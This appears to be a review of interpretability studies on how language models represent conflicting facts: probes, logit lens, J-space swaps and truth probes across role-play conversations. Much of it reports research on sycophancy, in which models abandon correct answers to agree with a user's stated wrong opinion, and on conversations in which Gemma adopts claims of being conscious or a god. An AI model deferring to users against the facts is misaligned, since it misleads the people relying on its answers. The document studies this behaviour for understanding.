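The researchers trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell conflicting prompts from consistent ones. For most kinds of conflict, AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Conflicts about time and shared names became detectable at the earliest layers, while misinformation and faulty inference became detectable at later ones. For differences of perspective, the signal peaked in the middle layers and then declined. As with other probes, these results don't show that the model uses the information.

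The model also favored whichever piece of evidence came first. Yang and colleagues ran the model on each piece of evidence alone and averaged the resulting activations. Compared with this average, the activation for the full prompt leaned toward the first piece of evidence at every layer. The model's summaries showed the same bias. The researchers estimated how much each piece of evidence contributed to the probability of a summary. When documents described different entities with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the total. Prompts contained about three documents, so an even share would be about a third.

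This comparison is only suggestive, because even a model that weighed the evidence evenly might not produce the average of the separate activations. In a further test using steering, adding a vector that pointed from the usual activation toward the average raised accuracy on conflicts about time from 19.5% to 38.7%. But a different vector, which made the model rely more on the prompt in general, raised it to 34.7%, so most of the first vector's gain may have little to do with the order of the evidence.

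### A user's wrong opinion

A user who states a wrong answer creates another conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with such a user sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always with a wrong letter. Seven models, each with about 7 billion weights, agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average.

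To follow the conflict through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the researchers read the logits for the four letters at each layer and computed a decision score for each option x:

DS(x) = (lₓ − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

Here lₓ is the logit for that option, and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four logits. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) The option with the highest logit always scores 1, and the one with the lowest scores 0. In the first ten layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer stood out. The runs with and without the user's opinion diverged around layers 16 to 19, and from about layer 19 the user's answer dominated in the runs with the opinion.

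When the prompt contained the user's opinion, the correct answer never gained a strong lead in the scores. The researchers note that the opinion seems to have prevented a preference for the correct answer from forming, although the paper's title describes truth being overridden. In the experiments with false examples, by contrast, GPT-J's accuracy was similar with true and false labels in the early layers and then diverged.

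The decision score hides how large a preference is. Logits of 5.0, 5.1, 5.0 and 5.0 give B a score of 1 and the other options 0, and so do logits of 5, 15, 5 and 5. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the lens's predictions over the whole vocabulary, using the KL divergence

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P is the prediction without the opinion and Q the prediction with it. The divergence stayed close to zero through the early and middle layers and rose sharply only near the end. The researchers infer two stages, a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in the model's representations.

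The delay could also come from the measures. The decision score uses only four letters and scales up even a tiny difference between them to the full range. The KL divergence covers every token, so a change in the ranking of the letters barely affects it while they have little probability. It also compares the lens's predictions rather than the activations themselves, so it can miss changes that the lens can't decode.

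The researchers also copied layer 32 activations between runs with the user's opinion and runs without it. Copying from a run without the opinion into a run with it reduced agreement with the user by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47%. Because layer 32 is at the very end of the network, these results show that the last activations carry the answer, but not where the opinion first influenced it.

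### What the lens misses

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for that earlier influence in the same version of Llama. They selected science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated a wrong answer. In the logit lens, the correct answer and the user's answer both stayed near chance until layer 16. After that, the correct answer rose in runs where the user gave no opinion, while the user's answer rose in runs where the user stated it.

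The researchers then replaced the activation at the last position, one layer at a time, with that from the run without an opinion. They measured how much of the original preference came back:

effect = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

where Δ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the user's answer. If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, the effect is 0.5, so patching has restored half of the preference.

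The effect began to rise around layer 12, several layers before the lens showed anything. As a control, the researchers swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one in prompts where no user stated an opinion. Patching into these runs had almost no effect before layer 17. So the early signal carries the user's opinion, and the model starts searching for the answer later.

A small group of attention heads in the earlier layers carries the user's opinion to the last token position. Probes could read the user's answer, but not the correct answer, from these heads. Setting the output of a few of them to zero removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama and barely changed accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads. In Llama, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same for open-ended questions without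 answer letters, so these heads don't just copy a letter.

Other heads, from layer 17 up, fetch the answer. They carried the correct answer in the runs without an opinion and the user's answer in the runs with one. A stated opinion can therefore change which answer the model fetches, so the model can agree with the user without first fetching the right answer and rejecting it. When the user only asks "Are you sure?" and names no alternative, a separate set of heads demotes the model's original answer and promotes a new one.

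How strongly a model leans toward the user's suggestion can also vary while it reasons in writing. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that activations at each step track this lean. They explained 48% of its variation in the smallest model and 74%, the highest share, in a reasoning model with 8 billion weights.

### Deference and ordinary updating

If a user's opinion redirects a model's search for an answer, the same mechanism may also respond to other kinds of new information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deference to users comes from a model's general ability to revise its answer in light of new information. On this view, the model fails by giving too much weight to an unsupported opinion.

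Two OpenAI models (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) received the same false claims from different sources. The models followed a claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and more often when the prompt gave its source a better track record. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. It made little difference whether the user or only an independent grader would see the reply, which is hard to explain if the model is mainly trying to please the user. Unsupported claims did have less effect when they came from a neutral third party than when they came from the user, so the user had some special influence.

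To test causation, the researchers searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for weights whose removal would make sycophantic replies less likely without disturbing ordinary ones. They estimated the effect of removing a weight w as −w · ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is a loss that rises as the reply becomes less likely. They then set 1,000 of the billions of weights in each model to zero. Sycophancy fell, even with new questions and other kinds of pressure, and performance on general tasks stayed close to normal. But the models also became less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources, although the researchers had used no such examples to choose the weights.

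When they repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. When they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, 70% to 85% were the same. The two behaviors therefore share part of their mechanism, but probably not all of it.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off by separating two kinds of revision: dropping a correct answer because the user objects, and correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist objections on a fact-checking task made it drop correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its errors about 50 points less often. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the two kinds of revision shared 32 to 45 of their 50 most influential MLP neurons and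 26 to 35 of their 50 most influential attention heads, depending on the model.

Some of this overlap is unsurprising because Ma and colleagues compared each kind of follow-up message with no follow-up. Components that respond to any second message could therefore appear on both lists, as could components that produce the model's final answer, whatever it is. A neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, would make a better baseline. The pruning experiment is stronger evidence because removing weights changed both behaviors.

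These findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. Early heads could carry claims from many sources, and each source's apparent reliability could affect how much weight its claim gets. If so, deleting these heads would also make the model less responsive to good evidence. The small effect on questions without an opinion doesn't rule this out, because those questions contain nothing for the model to update on.

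### Comparing the depths

The studies locate the conflict at quite different depths. In the broadest comparison, *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:".

| Study | Conflict | Model | Method | Where the difference appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Two learned facts | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Entropy in the logit lens | Layer 40 |
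| Ortu and colleagues | Learned fact and false statement | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | Logit lens | After the fifth layer |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Learned fact and false statement | 31 models | Logit lens | Second half of the network |
| Wang and colleagues | Learned fact and user's opinion | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Decision score | Layers 16 to 19 |
| Chen and colleagues | Learned fact and user's opinion | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Logit lens | After layer 16 |
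| Chen and colleagues | Learned fact and user's opinion | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Activation patching | Around layer 12 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they come from the same model and questions. The lens shows when an answer is nearly ready for output, while patching can detect information before it affects the choice. An estimate of when a conflict began that relies on the lens alone is therefore better read as the latest point at which it could have begun.

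This also applies to the late split in GPT-2 XL. There may also be a real difference between conflicts in the weights and in the prompt. A claim in the prompt is available to attention from the first layer, whereas a model with two learned facts has to retrieve both before they can compete. The table doesn't show how much of the gap this explains, because the models and measures differ too.

### Larger models and real facts

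The general pattern of late separation in the lens holds up well across model families, but its details are less stable. In the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, larger models tended to rely more on stored knowledge, though the effect varied between families. Some small models followed the prompt only because they had no stored answer to compete with it. For instance, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights recalled none of the book authors in the test even when the prompt contained no false statement, so testing them on those facts involved no conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge.

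Wording could matter more than model size. In Qwen3-14B, switching from the question format to "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the rate of answers from stored knowledge by 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. The same kind of paragraph lowered that share in some other model families. Post-training had no consistent effect either. Instruction-tuned versions relied on stored knowledge more than the base models did in Ministral-3, but less in Qwen3.

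Results about particular heads may be just as sensitive. Fouilhé and colleagues cite earlier work in which heads that promoted the prompt's answer and heads that promoted the stored answer switched roles when the conflict changed slightly. Ortu and colleagues found heads that suppress copying in two quite different models, but they used only one simple kind of prompt.

Larger models may also respond to cues that smaller ones ignore. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it made almost no difference whether users described themselves as beginners or experts, but the newer models that Shapira and colleagues tested were sensitive to a source's reliability. The comparison is imperfect, because a user's claim of expertise is weaker evidence than a source's track record, but it is a reason for caution about applying the layer-by-layer results to the newest models, for which Shapira and colleagues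 have only behavioral evidence.

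## Altering one representation of a fact and leaving the rest

Researchers can test whether a model has separate representations of a fact by editing one representation partway through a forward pass and then asking several questions that depend on the fact. If every answer changes to match the edit, the answers probably all depend on that representation. If some answers stay the same, the model must also represent the fact in a form that the edit didn't change. Creating a conflict by planting two answers in the weights or the prompt doesn't show how many separate representations the model has of each answer.

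*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports many experiments of this kind, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers made their edits in the J-space.

### How a swap works

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary a vector at every layer. Adding the vector for "Spanish" to an activation makes the model more likely, averaged over many texts, to say "Spanish" at that point or later. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a long enough mixture of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The J-space is much smaller because it allows only short mixtures. It contains the activations that are a sum of at most k of the vectors, none with a negative weight:

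c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with every cᵢ ≥ 0

The researchers usually set k to at most 25, which is roughly how many J-lens vectors are distinguishable from chance at a typical position in the middle layers. They search for the sum of this kind that is closest to a given activation and call it the activation's J-space component. This component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

To exchange "Spanish" for "French", the researchers take the two J-lens vectors, v_S and v_F, and find the amounts of each, c_S and c_F, that together best match the activation h. Then they trade the two amounts:

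h′ = h + (c_F − c_S)v_S + (c_S − c_F)v_F

If h contains 5 units of "Spanish" and 1 of "French", the new activation h′ contains 1 of "Spanish" and 5 of "French". The part of h at right angles to both vectors doesn't change. Later layers then compute with h′. The researchers usually repeat the swap over a band of middle layers, which makes it harder for the model to rebuild the original.

### A Spanish passage marked as French

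The experiment in which the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" had four kinds of task. Claude had to name the passage's language, answer questions that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through:

| Task | Without the swap | With "Spanish" swapped for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
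| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes (with one French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of task followed the swap on essentially every trial, but the swap hardly affected the continuation or the detection of a foreign sentence. The detection result, in the last row, suggests that the model had not come to treat the whole passage as French. If it had, it should have answered no, because a French sentence stands out in a Spanish passage but not in a French one.

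*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer on Hugging Face, describes this as two routes for using the same fact. The swap disrupts the route that makes the language available for reports and reasoning, but not the one that supports ordinary text processing.

However, the researchers applied the swap only to the question's tokens, not to the passage. During the continuation, attention could still retrieve unedited information from every Spanish word, so the copy that the edit missed might have been at another position in the text rather than in another part of the same activation. The model could also draw on the unedited passage when answering the author question, but the swap changed that answer anyway. The tasks therefore differ in which copy they rely on, though this experiment doesn't show exactly where the surviving copy is.

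### Line lengths

A second experiment edited every position in eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. Claude said the lines in one passage were 46 characters long. The researchers then swapped Claude's representation of each number in the forties for that of the corresponding number in the sixties throughout the passage. Claude now answered 65, close to the 66 that an exact swap would give. When asked for only the first letter of the number, it changed its answer from F to S. But when it continued the passage, it broke the line in the same place as before.

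Numbers hardly ever appear in the J-lens while Claude continues such a text, so there was almost nothing to swap. The unchanged line breaks are therefore weak evidence that the model ignores numbers in the J-space. The better evidence is that Claude placed the breaks correctly with almost no numbers there.

In the language experiment, by contrast, "Spanish" was present in the J-space during every task, but the edit didn't cover the passage. Neither experiment has both a concept that is present throughout and an edit that covers every position. Together, they are still good evidence that a model can hold one fact in separable forms that serve different uses, and that an intervention can make those forms inconsistent.

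### Unspoken steps

Swaps can also change a fact that the model has to work out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and recall how many legs spiders have. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step prompts, each time choosing a random replacement of the same type. The answer that fitted the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

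Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer itself, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that swapping the intermediate concept doesn't skip the second step by changing the answer directly. It could do so if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", but then both kinds of swap should have worked at the same depth.

As the model solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 21 and then 42. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on which intermediate result it replaced, so the later layers were calculating with it.

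Swapping the original 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect. The first addition therefore seems to take place outside the J-space, with only its result, 21, written there. A fact can thus move from a representation outside the J-space to one inside it within a single forward pass.

### The other nine-tenths

Because the J-space component is a small part of the activation, the rest might contain an equally usable copy of each concept. To test this, the researchers built a vector for each unspoken step without the J-lens. For "China", they averaged the activations over prompts that implied China through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component, which held about 10% to 15% of the variance, and the remainder.

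The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer to the one that fitted the new concept, over 90 two-step prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed |
|---|---|
| The two J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space component | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held at their original level | 6% |

The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder affects the answer mainly through the J-space. When the researchers changed the remainder, later layers could read the new concept from it and write the concept into the J-space, which then influenced the answer. When the researchers blocked this step, changing the remainder had little effect on the answer, although the remainder contained most of what the activation encoded about the concept.

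The difference was even larger on a simpler task, in which Claude had to think of, say, a sport and then name it. Swapping the J-space component put the replacement among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, and blocking re-entry reduced the 5% to zero. The researchers had scaled all the changes to the same size, so the remainder's smaller effect wasn't due to a weaker change.

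These results complicate the idea of two rival beliefs, because the larger part can update the smaller one within the same forward pass. In ordinary use, this would tend to keep them in agreement. An edit to the smaller part, the J-space, doesn't seem to spread to the larger one as easily, or at least not far enough to change the language in which Claude continues a passage.

### One edit, several questions

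If several kinds of question about a country share one representation, a single swap should change all the answers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a research summary for general readers, describes an experiment that replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The summary argues that if the model had used a separate copy for each kind of question, the swap would have changed only one answer.

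This is a good argument for a shared representation of countries, but the full results are more mixed. The researchers tried 192 swaps across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of them, and doubling the size of the change raised this to 101. At normal strength, the swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words. The other 34 successes, most of them with months, came from 96 trials with months and animals.

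When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The researchers offer two explanations for the failures with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, using a separate representation that the edit can't reach. Or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the words, in which case the researchers edited the wrong direction.

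### Removing the J-space

The researchers also deleted the active part of the J-space. At each position, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors from the activation over a band of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens that the intact model ranked among its top ten outputs, to avoid just blocking the answer.

Deleting the J-space across the widest band of layers reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Its scores on completing analogies, summarizing, translating and writing sonnets dropped below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact. But Sonnet 4.5 remained about as good as before at judging whether a text was positive or negative, picking the odd word out and finding answers in a passage. The deletion disturbed its next-token predictions much less on ordinary text than on the two-step questions.

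On factual questions, performance held up on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but dropped sharply on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. This suggests that a model needs the J-space less to recognize a correct answer than to produce one, though the two tests differ in other ways that could also explain the gap.

### Checking that bananas are yellow

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that checking a fact differs from recalling it. In this earlier Anthropic study, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered yes to the prompt "The color of a banana is yellow?" and no when "red" replaced "yellow".

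The color stated in the prompt and the word "banana" interacted directly in two groups of the model's attention heads, which the researchers call concordance heads and discordance heads. Concordance heads attended more strongly from the color to "banana" when the two fitted together, and activated a feature for plausible properties of things, which led to "yes". Discordance heads attended more strongly when the two clashed, and activated a feature for statements that don't fit, which led to "no". The researchers had expected the model to recall the color of bananas first and then compare it with the color in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

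To test this account, the researchers took the prompt with "yellow" and changed what these heads received from the position of the color. They suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from yes to no. Amplifying the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Turning a no into a yes took a stronger intervention than the reverse, perhaps because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of the claim, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

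The same heads were active when the model checked whether 18 + 5 = 23. It seemed to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart and to compare that difference with the 5 in the prompt. Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that it added 18 and 5 and compared the sum with 23.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that models have distinct mechanisms for computing an answer and for checking one. If so, a model could give inconsistent answers to "What color is a banana?" and "Is a banana yellow?" without first overruling either answer. There is no sign that Claude does this for bananas, and the two mechanisms presumably share some of what the model encodes at the word "banana". The evidence against a recall step also rests partly on not finding one, and the method may have missed it. The researchers call their conclusion preliminary and say it is still unclear how wide a range of properties these heads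 can check.

### When a swap fails

An unchanged answer after a swap is evidence of a separate representation only if the researchers edited the right thing. The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, but many names and concepts take several. When the researchers swapped the first token of "Tchaikovsky" for the first token of "Beethoven", Claude still answered that the composer of *Swan Lake* was Russian. They then built vectors for whole words, using activations from passages that lead up to each word. Swapping these vectors changed the answer to German, which shows that the composer's name was represented and that the first swap failed because of the tool.

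The researchers also can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. They describe the tasks that do as flexible and the others as automatic, but acknowledge that this distinction is unclear for many tasks of practical interest. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not depending on the J-space, but then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks bypass it. The distinction explains something only when there are other reasons to call a task automatic, such as a language model's extensive practice at continuing text.

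The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind this work, comment on it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The theory holds that the brain does most of its processing in separate specialized circuits and makes a small selection of information available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache see the language swap as a striking confirmation because it changed reports and inferences but not routine text prediction.

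Dehaene and Naccache also point out differences from the brain. Their theory predicts dedicated neurons for shared information, but the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, so the separate forms of a fact in Claude are not in separate places. The brain's circuits also contain loops that sustain and spread a representation. A forward pass runs in one direction, so a change in a late layer can't correct an earlier layer at the same position. 25 concepts also seemed like a lot to them, since people can typically hold only three or four items in mind. Later tests with lists of unrelated words suggested that the J-space holds only one or two such words at any one layer. Much of the larger number seems to come from related words that describe the same idea.

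The swap experiments all used Claude models, whose weights are not public, but Anthropic has released code for applying the J-lens to open models. *J-Space* reports a small test on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. After the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" ranked first in the J-lens at layers 22 to 24, before the readout shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. The test shows that the J-lens can also read out an unspoken step in a much smaller model from another company. It did not include a swap, so it doesn't show whether the model uses that step.

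The J-space researchers take no position on whether their findings have any bearing on subjective experience.

### Disagreement without an edit

The success rates of the swaps measure how often a forced disagreement changes the answer, but not how often representations of a fact disagree without intervention. A few other experiments in the J-space paper give some idea of how such disagreements could arise on their own.

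In one experiment, Claude was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python, and then read the code. The researchers measured how strongly "python" registered in the J-lens. They also trained a probe to recognize real Python code from the activation with its J-space component removed. They ran similar tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, using 24 examples for each. The instruction typically raised the imagined property in the J-lens by several standard deviations, but the probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its normal level. Text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations.

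A prompt alone can put the name of one programming language in the J-space while the rest of the activation represents another. The prompt specified this combination, so it isn't necessarily a conflict between beliefs. Similarly, a person can picture a red banana without believing that bananas are red. A word in the J-space therefore need not be something the model treats as true.

Perhaps more often, one of the representations is missing. A sentence in the past tense moved the probe for tense by six standard deviations but left "past" far down the J-lens ranking. In a related test, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When it only had to predict that word, it chose a suitable adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the J-lens. The term did appear, while Claude was still reading the same passage, when it had to name the word's part of speech. Whether a fact is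 represented in a form the J-lens detects can therefore depend on the task.

The two parts can also differ for a few layers. In the experiment that blended the embeddings of two countries, the J-space component had settled on one country in most trials by about halfway through the model. In many trials, the rest of the activation settled only in later layers. The blended input was artificial, but no one edited the activations after the first layer. A reading taken at the halfway point could therefore suggest a disagreement that would disappear before the model answered.

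A mismatch sometimes appears in the output. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by the Anthropic group in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. This example concerns the model's knowledge of its own processing, and the model may never have had an accurate representation of that processing to base its explanation on.

Researchers could estimate how often real disagreements occur by repeating the paired measurements from the JavaScript experiment on a large sample of ordinary prompts. They would count the cases in which the J-space and the probe indicate incompatible properties, and would also have to check that the mismatch lasts into the later layers and affects an answer. The existing examples can't supply this rate because they were built around an instruction to imagine something false.

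## Following truth probes through conversations and roles

A conversation can change how a model represents a fact without anyone editing its activations. To track this, researchers fit a truth probe once and reapply it after each turn. Lampinen and colleagues did this with Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version, and found reversals in which the probe came to classify false answers as factual. The model's beliefs may have changed, or it may represent as true whatever fits the role it is playing.

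### Fitting a truth direction

The researchers began with yes-or-no questions about basic facts, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They had a language model write the questions, then write a second version of each with the opposite answer. This made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a probe could not succeed just by recognizing one of the two words.

Gemma then read every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the researchers recorded the activation at that last word. Because they supplied both answers, they could see how the model represented an answer it would never have chosen. They used 90% of the questions to train a logistic regression, which gives each activation h a score:

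φ(h) = w · h + b

Training adjusts w and b until factual answers get high scores and the others get low ones. The vector w is the truth direction. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability that the answer is factual, a score of +2 to 88%, and a score of −1 to 27%.

The margin compares the two answers to each question and adds up the differences:

margin = Σ [φ(factual answer) − φ(other answer)]

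For the question about sound in space, if "No" scores +2 and "Yes" scores −1, the margin is 2 − (−1) = 3. If "No" later scores −1 and "Yes" scores +1.5, the margin falls to −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, which means the probe ranks the wrong answer above the right one.

The margin doesn't change when both answers' scores shift by the same amount. If both original scores fell by 2, to 0 and −3, the margin would still be 3. A similar shift occurred in a conversation about consciousness, where the scores of all the answers drifted toward "non-factual" and their order also reversed.

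### Opposite day

In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example exchanges followed. In one, the model said that all of the Fortune 500 companies were in Antarctica. The probe separated true from false answers less well after the announcement, and after the examples it scored false answers higher than true ones. A similar direction for ethical and unethical answers also reversed.

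Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. This is more plausible than two silly examples changing the model's beliefs about physics. They added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data and labeled them by the real facts, so that the new probe had to rely on a direction that tracked the facts even when the instructions inverted the answers. They used this probe in all later experiments.

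This rules out one confusion, but the new probe could still track the expected answer in other settings. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that below-chance probe accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model no longer represents the truth.

### Two conversations

For the main experiments, the researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced, replacing the original speaker's name with Gemma's. One was a published exchange between a person and another model about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. At different points in each conversation, the researchers tested general questions and questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). They counted "no" as the factual answer to that question, which is open to dispute.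 The chakras conversation is the better test because its right answers are clearer.

In both conversations, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic became negative. The researchers got a similar reversal when they held the consciousness conversation live, sending Gemma the user's messages with small changes to fit its replies.

The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct, in percent.

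| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

On questions about each conversation's topic, the model's answers and the probe's readings changed together, so the probe's reversal is not a sign that the model represented one answer and gave another. Earlier work had found that the opinions models state can shift as the context grows, and here the activations shifted too.

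The researchers expected some questions to stay stable, including identity questions such as "Are you a large language model?" Accuracy on the identity questions fell to 63.3% after the conversation in which the model had called itself a god, so which questions are off topic depends on the conversation.

The stability of general facts may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the probe's layer partly by how well the probe handled general questions inside these conversations. This favors layers where such facts hold steady. But the choice of layer can't explain the reversal, which appeared in nearly every layer from about a third of the way up the model, where the probe first became reliable. The conversation had therefore already affected which answers were represented as true in the first layers that distinguished true answers from false ones. By contrast, the conflicts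 found with the logit lens appear only near the output.

### Changing the role again

The representations can change back just as quickly, as they did in the scripted argument between two copies of a model. The researchers also added a final exchange to the chakras conversation. The user said the model had been under evaluation and asked it to review its replies, and the model's scripted answer criticized them as misleading. This exchange moved the margin for the chakras questions much of the way back, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

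Stories had much less effect. In these tests, the user asked for a story and the model's scripted reply told one. A story about a civilization hidden inside the sun left the margin almost unchanged. One about a language model named Gemma that became conscious changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversation about consciousness did. Apparently, the larger change requires earlier replies that make the claim in the model's own voice. This conclusion is tentative because there were only two stories, and they also differed from the conversations in content.

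In ordinary use, a model may take on another role without being asked. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which a second model played the user and the tested model had no special instructions. The tested model's activations moved furthest from its usual assistant persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and stayed within the assistant's range in coding and writing. These experiments measured the persona rather than truth, but they suggest that conversations like the one about consciousness are among the most likely to produce such shifts.

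### Smaller models and steering

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed the same reversals in a weaker form, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. The smallest model is also worse at using a long context, so size itself may not be the cause. The researchers wanted to repeat the tests on Qwen3 14B, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even with an empty prompt. Because this gave them no reliable baseline for measuring change, they repeated only the opposite-day test, which gave a similar reversal.

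They also tried steering Gemma with another direction, fitted at the token just before the model answers yes or no. Adding this vector made "yes" more likely with an empty prompt, but made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, it had much the same effect as with the empty prompt, so a researcher who had checked only that conversation would have wrongly concluded that the vector was dependable.

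The steering direction came from a different position, so this result doesn't show that the truth direction causes the model's answers. The main experiments can't show this either, because they read the activation after the answer is in the text. The researchers add that asking a question could itself shift the model into a different role.

### Playing Darwin

It is easier to say what a historical figure would have believed than what a model that has called itself a god should believe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black used figures such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether but rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false. If playing Darwin changes what the model represents as true, its representation of the aether claim should shift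 toward true relative to that of the orbit claim.

The researchers wrote 120 statements of each kind for ten historical figures and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and they induced the personas in four ways:

- a system prompt that gave the person's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge
- up to 32 questions and answers with biographical facts that never named the person
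- fine-tuning on 300 answers in character
- Open Character Training, which trains the model on a written description of the person's voice and worldview, and then on self-descriptions in character

Only the first two leave the weights unchanged. The model stayed in character in every answer about its identity with the system prompt, and in about half of them with 32 biographical facts.

The truth scores changed much less than the model's words. The system prompt and the biographical facts both made claims the person would have believed score higher than other false claims. With the system prompt, the gap was 0.86 in the probe's raw units and appeared for all 15 personas. But the two kinds of false claim still scored close together, so the claim that the aether exists did not score like a true one.

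The advantage also depended little on the particular person. Biographical facts about the other personas produced about three-quarters of it, and neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica produced more than a third. In Qwen3 8B, by contrast, only facts about the right person had a positive effect.

To compare the trained models, the researchers rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning on answers in character raised the score of the person's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, while claims that were both true and accepted in the person's time scored 0.86. Most of the 0.43 must predate the training, perhaps because claims that people once believed tend to sound plausible.

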